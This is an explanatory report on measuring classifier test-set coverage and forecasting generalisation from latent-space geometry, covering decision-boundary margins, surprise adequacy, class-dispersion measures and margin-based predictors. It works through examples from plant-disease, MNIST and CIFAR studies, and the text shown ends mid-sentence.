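# Using a neural network's internal representations to find untested inputs near decision boundaries and to judge its generalisation

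## Background: classifiers, latent space, decision boundaries and test sets

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which compute long lists of intermediate numbers from the input before assigning a class. Developers judge these networks mainly by their accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of those examples that the network classifies correctly, and it is often 99% or more. Since at least 2018, researchers have tried to use the intermediate numbers to help judge what this figure implies about inputs the network has not yet processed.

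Studies of leaf disease show that a classifier can be highly accurate on held-out photographs but do poorly on photographs from another source. Ho-Lam and Nguyen (2026), in *TinyCNN*, trained several networks to recognise 38 combinations of crop and disease. The most accurate, a compact design called MobileNetV2, misclassified only 19 of 8,146 held-out photographs, an accuracy of 99.77%. These photographs came from PlantVillage, a collection shot mostly under controlled conditions and often against a clean background. On PlantDoc, a collection taken in natural surroundings, the same network correctly classified 72 of 252 photographs (28.57%). Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, found a similar drop, from 99.35% on PlantVillage to just over 31% on two small sets of images gathered online, where random guessing would give 2.63%.

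### From input to class

A computer stores a photograph as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values for each pixel, 150,528 in all. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output, then usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels of the training examples. After that the weights stay fixed.

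TinyCNN, a small network that Ho-Lam and Nguyen designed, has five convolution stages, each of which runs a set of small filters over every part of the image. An averaging step then reduces the output to 256 numbers. These form a latent vector, the list of activations that one layer produces for one input. If we treat each number as a coordinate, every photograph is a point in a 256-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space, and we can measure the distance between two photographs with the ordinary (Euclidean) formula.

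In the last step, the network uses a list of 256 weights, w_i, and one constant, b_i, for each class i. It multiplies the latent vector z by the weights entry by entry, adds up the products and adds the constant. The result, w_i·z + b_i, is the raw score of class i, called its logit. TinyCNN computes 38 logits and predicts the class with the largest. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities, without changing their order.

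Every layer has its own latent space. LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, ends in layers of 120, 84 and 10 numbers. The 84 are the last hidden layer and the 10 are the logits, one per digit. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues, 2025) calls the logit layer the last hidden layer and measures distances on the logits, so its latent space for LeNet-5 has ten dimensions rather than the 84 a reader might expect. The choice of layer matters because the class nearest to a given input can differ between the two layers.

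### Decision boundaries and margins

A decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest class scores are equal, so the predicted class changes there. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary for a pair of classes as all the points where their two logits are equal. This set affects the prediction only where no third class scores higher.

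A point's margin is its distance to the nearest decision boundary, or the length of the shortest move that would change the predicted class. Researchers use "margin" for the difference between two output scores, a distance in input space or a distance in a hidden layer, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains. In this report, it always means a distance in a stated space.

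In the last hidden layer anyone who has the weights can compute the margin exactly. Take a latent vector z with predicted class i, and a rival class j. The gap between their logits is

g(z) = (w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j.

The gap is positive at z and zero wherever the two classes tie. Because g is linear, the points of a tie form a flat surface, a hyperplane, at right angles to the direction w_i − w_j. The shortest route from z to that surface therefore runs straight along this direction, and a step of length t towards the surface lowers the gap by t times ‖w_i − w_j‖, the length of the vector w_i − w_j. The gap reaches zero after a distance of

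|(w_i − w_j)·z + b_i − b_j| / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

The margin of z is the smallest of these distances over all rivals j. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, prove that the formula is exact for the rival whose surface is nearest. For the other rivals it gives only a lower bound on how far z must move before the network predicts them, because a third class may outscore both i and j where they tie. *DeepFool* (2015), which concerns the smallest changes that fool a network, had already described this geometry for linear classifiers. Each class occupies a many-sided region with flat faces, and the margin is the distance to the closest face.

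For the logit layer the formula shrinks. The coordinates are now the scores themselves, so w_i is a list with a one in place i and zeros everywhere else, and the constants vanish. The difference w_i − w_j then contains a single 1 and a single −1, and its length is √2. With z_i now standing for the logit of class i, the distance is

|z_i − z_j| / √2.

Suppose a network gives an input logits of 10 for class A, 5 for B and 4 for C, and that ‖w_A − w_B‖ is 2.5 and ‖w_A − w_C‖ is 4. In the last hidden layer, the input is 5/2.5 = 2 from the boundary with B and 6/4 = 1.5 from the boundary with C, so the boundary with C is nearer even though B has the second-highest logit. In the logit layer, the distances are about 3.5 and 4.2, so the boundary with B is nearer.

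The scale of these distances is also arbitrary. In a network whose non-linear function replaces negative values with zero, doubling every weight and constant leading into a layer and halving the weights leading out of it doubles all distances within that layer but leaves the predictions exactly the same. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) includes the same observation. A latent distance of 25 in one network therefore cannot be compared directly with a distance of 6 in another.

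There is no exact formula for earlier layers because all the later layers bend the boundary, so researchers use approximations. The same is true of image space, where Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is curved and close to ordinary photographs in a great many directions.

### What a held-out test set measures

Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random. Ho-Lam and Nguyen divided 54,305 PlantVillage images into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for the final test, keeping the class proportions the same in each part. Because the test images are drawn at random from the same source as the training images, the error rate on them estimates the error rate over that whole source. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows how to calculate the precision of this estimate. With n test examples, its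 standard deviation is at most √(0.25/n), so 2,500 examples are enough to reduce it to one percentage point, and about 10,000 give 95% confidence that the estimate is within one point of the true rate. A more cautious calculation, which does not rely on n being large, gives a requirement of about 15,000 examples.

The estimate is even more precise when errors are rare. With 19 errors in 8,146 photographs, its standard deviation is roughly 0.05 percentage points. For the 252 field photographs it is still under 3 points, so chance in sampling cannot explain a 71-point fall in accuracy.

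The calculation assumes that the test set played no part in choosing the network. If a developer tries twenty networks and keeps the one that does best on the test set, its score there will tend to overstate its accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the test examples come from the same population as the inputs the network will be used on, which was not true for the leaves. Another 100,000 PlantVillage test photographs would have cut the standard deviation of the PlantVillage accuracy estimate from about 0.05 of a percentage point to about 0.015, but would not have improved the estimate of the network's accuracy in a field.

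Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, states this formally: the error on a benchmark equals the error in deployment only if the two populations roughly match. Verma's example is a widely used collection of real and fake news, in which every real article came from a single newswire and the fake ones came from other outlets. After Verma removed duplicates and obvious giveaways such as the agency's name, a simple classifier still had an F1 score of 0.98 on the held-out articles (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). On an independent collection of political claims, that classifier and two others ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. House style separated the classes in both the training and held-out articles, so the random split could not expose a classifier that relied on it.

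Operational inputs are the inputs a network receives in use, and distribution shift is any difference between the population they come from and the population the training data came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) classifies shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not, as when leaves are photographed against soil instead of grey card. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same, as in a year when rust is unusually common. Under concept shift, the correct label itself changes, as it would if plant pathologists revised the distinction between two diseases. Real shifts often combine these types. The PlantDoc photographs differ from PlantVillage's in background and lighting, and they also cover 27 classes instead of 38.

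For testing, a more important distinction is whether a shift keeps the same classes or adds new ones. New weather, a new sensor or a new hospital keeps the same classes. In the cancer-detection data that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) uses, for example, the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. Such shifts can still severely reduce performance. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, only on laboratory photographs of crops. It scored an F1 of 96.7 out of 100 on other laboratory photographs and 4.3 on field photographs. When trained only on field photographs, it scored 73.2 in the field and 13.4 in the laboratory. In both cases, the network mostly misclassified the kind of photograph it hadn't been trained on, even though the correct class was among those it could choose.

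The network predicts the class with the largest logit, so when it is given a disease that is not among its 38 classes, it will wrongly name one of the 38. Liu and Qin assume that a classifier cannot make meaningful predictions about classes absent from training, so they build a separate detector to flag inputs from those classes. How often such inputs occur depends on the setting, and test data may not reflect this. In CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant that appears in *Available Guardrails* (2026), 18.18% of the official test mixture falls outside every class, compared with 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation.

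Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for both situations. Ho-Lam and Nguyen apply it to field photographs of leaves with known diseases. Liu and Qin test their detector by giving photographs of house numbers to a network trained on animals and vehicles. A method that works on the house numbers may not work on the leaves.

### Where a latent vector can lie

Vekariya and colleagues distinguish three places where a test input's latent vector can fall. If it lies close to the latent vectors of training data and far from any decision boundary, the network classifies the input correctly and with high confidence. If it lies near a boundary, a little noise or blur is enough to change the prediction. If it lies in a sparse region, far from all training data, then training included no similar example. Vekariya and colleagues use "untested regions" for the parts of the latent space that lie outside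 the training distribution and that the test set does not reach, and they want more test data from there.

Being near a boundary is different from being far from all training data, and much of the dispute depends on this difference. For example, suppose a latent space has only two dimensions, with the training examples of one class tightly clustered around (−3, 0), those of the other around (3, 0), and the boundary a vertical line halfway between them. An input at (0.1, 0) is 0.1 units from the boundary, so a very small move would change its predicted class. An input at (30, 0) is far from all the training data, 27 units from the nearest cluster, but it is also 30 units from the boundary, so its predicted class is very hard to change, whether or not it is the right one. An input at (0.1, 30) is both far from the training data and close to the boundary. If the two clusters overlapped, some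 of the training examples would lie on the boundary.

Real latent spaces are less tidy, but there is evidence that being far from the training data and being near a decision boundary are distinct in them too. Liu and Qin found that the average distance to the decision boundaries grows as latent vectors move away from the mean of the training data, which is hard to reconcile with treating remote inputs as borderline ones. The scores used for test sets mostly measure remoteness. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares an input's distance from the nearest training example of its predicted class with the spacing between classes, and Latent Space Class Dispersion (LSCD) averages the distances of test inputs from the centre of their true class. Neither measures the distance to a boundary, yet Vekariya and colleagues propose LSCD for characterising untested regions near the boundaries.

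On their view, latent distances measure the quality of a test set, because inputs that spread further from the training data exercise more of the network's possible behaviour. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* rests on a second view, that latent geometry, especially the margins of the training examples, predicts how well a network will do on new inputs. The third view is that only operational inputs with correct labels, and no measurement inside the network, can support a claim about its performance in use.

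## The view that latent distances show what a test set has missed

Once an input has passed through one of a network's last layers, the rest of the calculation depends only on the latent vector that layer produces. Two photographs with the same latent vector therefore get the same class scores, however different they look to a person. Vekariya and colleagues infer that the latent space contains every behaviour the network is capable of, so a tester should check how much of that space the test set has reached. If 10,000 test images all produce latent vectors close to the centres of their classes, the tester has in effect tried a few easy cases thousands of times.

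Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, illustrate this with two networks that receive the same test images of 3s and 9s. One network scatters the images across its latent space, some near the centres of the two classes and some near the boundary. The other places them all near the centres. Mani and colleagues hypothesise that the first network's accuracy is more trustworthy, even though the second network looks like the better classifier. Their reason is that only the first network was tested on inputs that it could easily have got wrong, so the second network's accuracy doesn't show how it would handle such inputs.

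People who hold this view expect inputs that the test set missed to turn up in use. Vekariya and colleagues think it unlikely that data from the field will always resemble the training data, and Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, argue that networks are more prone to error on unfamiliar inputs. Software testers check inputs near a boundary because some errors appear only there. If a program should give a discount from the age of 65, testers enter 64, 65 and 66, because a programmer who wrote "over 65" by mistake would wrongly exclude people aged exactly 65. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) points out that this is harder with images, since no specification divides the space of possible photographs into regions. But a trained classifier has boundaries between its classes, and a tester can look for inputs close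 to them.

### From lines of code to latent vectors

The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that run at least once during testing. If the tests run 700 lines of a 1,000-line program, they cannot expose an error in the other 300. Measuring coverage shows developers which code they haven't tested, but full coverage doesn't prove the program correct, since a line can work for one input and fail for another.

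Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network because almost the same code, a long series of multiplications and additions, runs for every input, so one photograph is enough to cover it. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. Neurons are units that each compute one activation, and neuron coverage is the share of them whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, for at least one test input. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, inputs that were less natural and more biased predictions. A few inputs can also activate every neuron while many misclassifications remain undiscovered.

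Kim and colleagues also objected that a measure that counts neurons outside their training range ignores how far outside it they are. If a neuron's activation never exceeded 3 on the training inputs, the measure counts activations of 3.1 and 300 the same. Kim and colleagues therefore wanted a continuous score for each input, relative to the training data, which led them to use distances.

Tests that cover a region of latent space can miss errors there, just as a test can run a faulty line of code and still get the right result. Inputs with the same latent vector get the same answer from the network, even if their correct answers differ. If a leaf has a disease that the network was never trained on, its latent vector may still lie near the centre of apple scab. A test set full of ordinary apple scab would then cover that region without exposing the error. The view therefore depends on the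 assumption by Vekariya and colleagues that, in a well-trained network, the inputs of a class lie close together around its centre and the network classifies inputs there correctly.

### Surprise as distance from the training data

Kim and colleagues call a test input surprising if its latent vector lies far from those of comparable training inputs. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) puts a number on this. The tester first runs the network on all the training inputs and stores each latent vector with the class that the network predicted. For a test input x there are then three steps:

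1. Among the training inputs with the same predicted class as x, find the one whose latent vector is nearest to that of x. Call it x_a.
2. Starting from x_a, not from x, find the nearest training input with a different predicted class. Call it x_b.
3. Divide the distance between x and x_a by the distance between x_a and x_b.

With z(x) for the latent vector of x, the formula is

DSA(x) = ‖z(x) − z(x_a)‖ / ‖z(x_a) − z(x_b)‖.

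As an example, a layer with only two activations has a two-dimensional latent space. Class A has training points at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and class B has them at (8, 0) and (10, 0). Two test inputs, both of class A and both classified as A, are at P = (4, 0) and Q = (2, 6). The nearest class A training point to P is (2, 0), which is 2 units away, and the nearest class B point to (2, 0) is (8, 0), which is 6 units from it. The DSA of P is therefore 2/6, or 0.33. The nearest class A point to Q is also (2, 0), but it is 6 units away, so the DSA of Q is 6/6 = 1.0, which makes Q the more surprising input by this measure.

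Dividing by the spacing between classes removes the layer's arbitrary scale, since doubling every distance doubles both parts of the fraction. Kim and colleagues also propose that inputs nearer to a class boundary are more surprising and more valuable as tests. They use the ratio as a rough sign of this nearness, although the formula does not include the boundary's position.

DSA does not apply to a network that predicts a quantity, such as a steering angle, because there are no classes to compare. For those networks, Kim and colleagues offer a second score, the negative logarithm of the estimated density of training data around the test input's latent vector. Inputs in sparser regions therefore score higher.

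To get from single inputs to a test set, they divide the range from 0 to some upper bound U into n intervals of equal width. Distance-based surprise coverage (DSC) is the share of these intervals that contain the DSA of at least one test input:

DSC = (number of intervals filled) / n.

Kim and colleagues set U at 2.0 and n at 1,000, so each interval is 0.002 wide. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered 46.0% of the intervals for a small convolutional network. Those of CIFAR-10, small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, covered 66.2% for a larger network. The researchers then added 5,000 adversarial images, which are ordinary images altered slightly to fool the network, and coverage rose to 72.3% for MNIST and 84.1% for CIFAR-10. In their view, a good test set contains inputs ranging from very similar to the training data to very different from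 it.

A DSC of 46% doesn't show how much of the latent space is untested, because DSC divides up the range of one score and not the space itself. In the example, an input at (2, −6) has the same DSA as Q, so it would add nothing to the coverage, even though it lies 12 units from Q on the far side of the training data. The percentage also depends on how the range is divided. P and Q fill 2 of 1,000 intervals, or 0.2%, but with four intervals of width 0.5 they would fill half.

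Kim and colleagues point out two differences from code coverage. First, an input's surprise has no limit, while a program has a finite number of statements. They need the upper bound because a very high score may just mean that the input is irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Second, one test can run hundreds of lines of code, but each input has a single DSA and so fills at most one interval. A tester therefore needs at least 1,000 inputs to fill all 1,000 intervals.

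The results can also depend heavily on which layer the tester chooses. Kim and colleagues used DSA to tell adversarial CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones and measured success by AUC, where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. For images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, AUC rose from 79.1% at the first layer to 94.5% at the deepest. For images made with the fast gradient sign method, a simpler attack, it was 83.3% at an early layer but 70.4% at the deepest.

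The best evidence in their paper that a range of surprise is useful comes from retraining. They trained existing networks further on sets of 100 adversarial or synthetic images, chosen either from the lowest quarter of the range of surprise or from progressively wider parts of it. Images from the full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups. This supports choosing training data with varied surprise. It gives weaker support for using DSC to grade test sets, because an image can be useful for training without being the kind most needed in a test set.

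DSA is slow to compute because it compares each test input with the stored training inputs. For MNIST, with 10,000 test and 60,000 training images, that can mean calculating 600 million distances. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, rewrote the software to handle many inputs at once. On a desktop computer, this cut the time for the MNIST test set from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds, with the same results. When they stored only a random third of the training data, DSA was less than 1% worse at separating adversarial images from ordinary ones.

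Weiss and colleagues also noticed that a single mislabelled or unusual training example can make a nearby test input look unsurprising, so they tried keeping only the most typical training examples. This worked no better than choosing examples at random. To check how much the scores depend on randomness in training, they trained the same network 100 times. DSA's average AUC on adversarial images was 0.971, with a standard deviation of 0.008, so it was fairly stable across training runs. All of these experiments used MNIST, a small and clean dataset.

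Later researchers kept the intervals but changed the score. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 studies, lists versions that use Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the training data spread in each direction. It also lists one that counts only the intervals with the highest surprise.

### Class centres, confidence and the standard test sets

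Mani and colleagues proposed four measures, each describing a different aspect of a test set. Let n be the number of test inputs, n_i the number in class i, and C the number of classes.

Equivalence partitioning compares the size of each class with an equal share:

EP_i = n_i · C / n.

A class with an equal share of the test set scores 1, which they consider ideal. In a test set of 1,000 images and ten classes, a class with 150 images scores 1.5. (The formula in their paper has C in the denominator instead of n, evidently by mistake.)

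Centroid positioning is the share of a class's test inputs that lie within a chosen distance r of the class centroid, the average of the latent vectors of that class:

CP_i = (inputs of class i within r of the centroid) / n_i.

If r were 4 in the example above, P would be inside, since it lies 3 units from the centroid of A at (1, 0). Q would be outside, since it lies 6.08 units from the centroid. CP for class A would be 0.5.

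Boundary conditioning is the share of a class's test inputs that the network classifies with a confidence between two limits, θ₁ and θ₂, where confidence is the softmax probability of the predicted class:

BC_i = (inputs of class i with confidence between θ₁ and θ₂) / n_i.

Pairwise boundary conditioning does the same for each pair of classes. For instance, it checks whether the test set has doubtful cases between 1 and 7 as well as between 3 and 9.

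Mani and colleagues want CP to be close to 0 and as many inputs as possible to be near the boundaries. Taken literally, these goals imply that a perfect test set would have no typical examples. That conflicts with their own requirement that test inputs be well spread through the latent space, and with Kim and colleagues' preference for the full range. A tester could more sensibly treat a CP near 1 as a warning than aim for 0.

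Neither boundary measure includes a distance. Both assume that a network's confidence is low near a boundary. With two classes, the confidence is exactly 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the two logits, so a confidence of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.41 and a distance of 0.29 from the boundary in the logit layer. But doubling the weights and constants of the final step doubles the gap and raises the confidence from 0.6 to 0.69 without moving the input or the boundary in the last hidden layer. With ten classes, confidence is an even less reliable guide to distance, because an input exactly on a boundary can have any confidence from 0.1, if all ten scores are equal, to almost 0.5, if the other eight are very low. The limits θ₁ and θ₂ therefore have to suit the network. Mani and colleagues set theirs by experiment and warn that different limits could give different results.

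They applied the measures to the standard test sets of five image collections, with three networks for each: LeNet (an early design with five trainable layers) and the deeper VGG-19 and ResNet-20. They used the last convolutional layer for centroid positioning.

These test sets were acceptable by an older standard, which requires test and training data to have the same distribution. The two distributions overlapped closely in every class of CIFAR-10 and of SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. In MNIST, they differed noticeably only for the digits 2, 7 and 8. Equivalence partitioning revealed a problem only in SVHN, where some digits are much more common than others.

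The latent measures gave different results. ResNet and VGG placed most of the MNIST and SVHN test images near the class centroids, while LeNet, generally the least accurate of the three, spread them more widely. On CIFAR-10, ResNet was more accurate than VGG (92.4% against 91.0%) but had fewer test inputs near its boundaries. Mani and colleagues suggest that the accurate networks may not have been tested thoroughly.

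LeNet's wider spread on SVHN could be partly due to its errors. It classified 89.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.8% for VGG and 96.4% for ResNet, so it had about three times as many misclassified images that could widen the spread. On MNIST, the accuracies were 99.49% for LeNet, 99.61% for VGG and 99.60% for ResNet. The largest gap, 0.12 percentage points, is 12 images in 10,000, far too few to explain a difference in where most of the images lie. The latent space for MNIST therefore contains information that the accuracy figure does not, as this view requires.

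Latent distances depend on the network as well as the test set. The MNIST images were the same for all three networks, yet a team that replaces LeNet with ResNet will find that the same test set scores worse on these measures. Mani and colleagues accept this and argue that testing should be specific to each network, because each learns its own boundaries. They then generated extra test inputs to fill the gaps. But a network may group each class tightly because it separates the classes well, in which case the shortage of borderline inputs is partly a sign of success.

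### Finding the boundary by bisection

Bisection finds a point on a decision boundary, whereas low confidence only hints that one is near. The procedure starts with two inputs that the network assigns to different classes and classifies the point halfway between them. If the midpoint gets the same class as the first input, there must be a boundary between the midpoint and the second input, so the search continues in that half. Otherwise, it continues in the half next to the first input. Each repetition halves the distance, so after ten it is less than a thousandth of the original. Bisection works on pixels, or on latent vectors if only the remaining layers are run. It needs no true labels because it depends only on the network's predictions.

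DeepBoundary, a testing method by Liu and colleagues, bases its measure of boundary coverage on bisection. Its appeal is that it targets the boundary directly, without inferring the boundary's position from confidence or from distances to training data. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the point that studying a boundary requires samples close to it.

Bisection can only find boundary points on the lines between the pairs that the tester starts from. A boundary in a space of 84 or 256 dimensions is an enormous surface, and a few thousand lines cross it in only a few thousand places. When bisection is done on pixels, the midpoints are also odd inputs. The midpoint between a photograph of a 1 and one of a 7 looks like a double exposure, which the network is unlikely to receive from a camera.

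### Dispersion around the class centres

Vekariya and colleagues' Latent Space Class Dispersion (LSCD) is simpler than DSA. The tester computes the centroid c_i of each class from the training data, then takes the test inputs whose true class is i and averages their distances from it:

LSCD_i = (1/n_i) · Σ ‖z(x) − c_i‖, summed over the test inputs x of class i.

LSCD is the average of these values over all classes, weighted equally. In the example, the centroid of A is (1, 0), and P and Q are 3 and 6.08 units from it, so the value for class A is 4.54. Each training point of A is 1 unit from the centroid, so the training value is 1.

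Vekariya and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring this to DSA (which they confusingly write as DSC, even for a single input). The first is that DSA compares an input with its predicted class. For example, a third test input, S = (7, 0), belongs to A, but the network classifies it as B. The nearest training point of B is only 1 unit from S, and the nearest point of A is 6 units from that B point, so S has a DSA of 0.17. This is the lowest of the three inputs, even though S is the only one the network got wrong. The distance from S to the centroid of its true class is 6, twice that of P.

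The other reason is outliers. If the training data for A also included a stray point at (2, 5), Q would have a neighbour 1 unit away, and its DSA would drop from 1.0 to 0.13. The centroid of A would move too, and Q's distance from it would fall from 6.08 to 4.38. With thousands of training points instead of three, one stray point would hardly move the centroid, but it could still be Q's nearest neighbour.

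LSCD is also quick to compute, because it compares each input with only one point. Vekariya and colleagues computed it for 129 networks in 2 minutes 45 seconds in total, whereas the faster version of DSA took about 100 minutes.

Vekariya and colleagues conclude that other regions of the latent space remain untested if accuracy is high, say above 90%, and the test set's LSCD is close to the training set's or lower. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, LSCD was 25.10 on the training set and 25.27 on the test set. For a different network on SVHN, it was 6.08 and 6.14. Both test values are within about 1% of the training values, so by this rule both test sets leave regions untested. Images that the researchers had transformed until the network misclassified them scored about twice as high.

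A properly made test set will almost always violate the rule. If developers split one collection at random and the network generalises well to the held-out part, the test inputs should lie about as far from the centroids as the training inputs do. A match between the two values therefore mostly confirms that both sets came from the same source, which the developers already knew. Vekariya and colleagues also take a match as a sign that the network may have overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of its training examples. But overfitting would more naturally leave the test inputs further from the centroids than the training inputs.

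LSCD also lacks a property that people expect of coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review of another measure, names monotonicity as a core principle, which means that adding tests should never lower the score. DSC is monotonic because a filled interval stays filled, but LSCD is an average, so adding a test can lower it. If Q is the only input from class A in a test set, the LSCD for that class is 6.08, and adding P lowers it to 4.54. A tester could raise the LSCD of the MNIST test set by deleting the most typical digits. A thousand copies of Q would also score 6.08, even though they would test only one point.

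LSCD also has no maximum, so no value corresponds to having tested everything. By contrast, a percentage lets testers set a target, such as 80% coverage, as Guo and colleagues note. Unlike DSA, LSCD changes with the scale of the layer, so the only natural reference point is the training value for the same network.

The measures differ in what a tester must have before computing them:

| Measure | True labels of test inputs | Training data | Choices to make |
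|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Not needed | Latent vectors and predicted classes | Layer |
| DSC | Not needed | Latent vectors and predicted classes | Layer, number of intervals, upper bound |
| Equivalence partitioning | Needed | Not needed | None |
| Centroid positioning | Needed | Class centroids | Layer, radius r |
| Boundary conditioning | Needed only to sort results by class | Not needed | Limits θ₁ and θ₂ |
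| Bisection | Not needed | Not needed | Pairs of inputs, when to stop |
| LSCD | Needed | Class centroids | Layer |

The column on labels probably matters most in practice, because labelling is expensive. A team with a million unlabelled photographs and the money to label 2,000 could compute DSA for all of them, then label some from each part of the range that its test set leaves empty. It couldn't use LSCD this way, because LSCD measures the distance to the centroid of the true class, which the team doesn't know until it has labelled the photograph. Once it has the labels, it can count the errors directly, so LSCD is worth computing only if it adds information to that count.

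## The view that latent geometry forecasts how a network will generalise

LSCD and the surprise scores measure the quality of a test set. Other researchers use similar measurements to judge the network itself, forecasting how well it will do on new data from how the latent vectors of familiar data are arranged. The forecast needs no examples of the new data, so a developer could make it before anyone uses the network.

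Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare this approach to medicine. Doctors use blood pressure and cholesterol to anticipate illness before symptoms appear, and they linked cholesterol to heart disease well before they knew how the body processes fats. Chou and colleagues look for similar markers for neural networks. Each marker is a single number, computed from a network and familiar data, that indicates how the network may fail later. They call this a top-down approach, in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the features and circuits inside a network. A marker doesn't need to explain a failure, but researchers must check it against what actually happens.

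### Margins and the generalisation gap

Early work used margins to predict the generalisation gap, a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on test data. Training accuracy alone is a poor guide to the gap, because large networks can fit randomly labelled images almost perfectly. For example, *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* compares three networks that all classified nearly 100% of their CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but had test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. In the hidden layers, the training images tended to lie further from the decision boundaries in the networks with higher test accuracy. This makes intuitive sense, since a wide margin around a training image leaves room for similar new images to fall on the correct side.

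The exact formula for the margin holds only in the last hidden layer, so for earlier layers the researchers estimated it from the slope of the scores. If z is the latent vector at the chosen layer, f_i the logit of the true class and f_j the highest logit of any other class, the first-order margin is

d(z) = (f_i(z) − f_j(z)) / ‖∇f_i(z) − ∇f_j(z)‖.

The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a small move from z can change that gap. If the gap is 6 and can shrink by at most 3 per unit of distance, the estimated margin is 2. The true distance may be longer or shorter, because the rate can change on the way to the boundary.

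The researchers divided each margin by the square root of the total variance of the layer's activations, to remove the layer's arbitrary scale. They used only correctly classified training images, and recorded the median, the two quartiles and two outlier limits of the margins at each layer. With four layers, including the input, this gave 20 numbers per network. They predicted the gap using a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers.

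| Networks | Number trained | Range of the gap (percentage points) | Adjusted R² | R² on networks left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

R² is the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains, and adjusted R² corrects for the number of inputs to the regression. These are very good fits. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the adjusted R² fell from 0.87 with several layers to 0.44 with only the best single layer.

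The researchers deliberately made the networks differ, for instance by mislabelling 20% of the training images for some of the convolutional ones. A regression can more easily explain a large share of the variation when the networks differ this much, and the fit was weakest where the gap varied least. Fitting the regression also requires a collection of networks whose test accuracy is already known. A developer with one new network and no such collection could compute the 20 numbers but couldn't use them to predict the gap.

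The gap in these experiments is also between performance on the training data and on a test set from the same source. A few thousand held-out images are enough to measure that gap directly, with known precision. A forecast is mainly useful when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside, or when the aim is to compare many candidate designs without a validation set.

### The 2020 competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) set a harder test in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, without fitted coefficients. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was meant to be larger for networks with a larger gap. The organisers ran it on eight groups of networks, 550 in all, and chose the winners using four groups that the entrants never had access to. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but two networks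 of the same design could differ in test accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

A measure could do well in such a contest just by tracking a network's depth, if deeper networks happened to generalise better. The organisers therefore compared networks that shared settings such as depth and learning rate. For each pair, they checked which network had the higher value of the measure, and scored the measure by how much this helped in guessing which had the larger gap. The score, called conditional mutual information, is 0 if the measure doesn't help and 100 if it always determines which gap is larger.

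The winners were Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Their best entry multiplied two quantities. The first, the Davies-Bouldin index, measures how tightly the latent vectors of each class cluster. For two classes it is

(S_i + S_j) / M_ij,

where S is the typical distance of a class's latent vectors from their centroid and M_ij is the distance between the two centroids. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the training points of A and B each lie 1 unit from their centroid, and the centroids are 8 units apart, so the index is 2/8 = 0.25. Natekar and Sharma considered using only the average distance to the centroid, the quantity behind LSCD, but decided that it would probably fail for networks of different shapes, whose latent spaces aren't comparable. Their second quantity was the error rate on blends of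 two training images of the same class.

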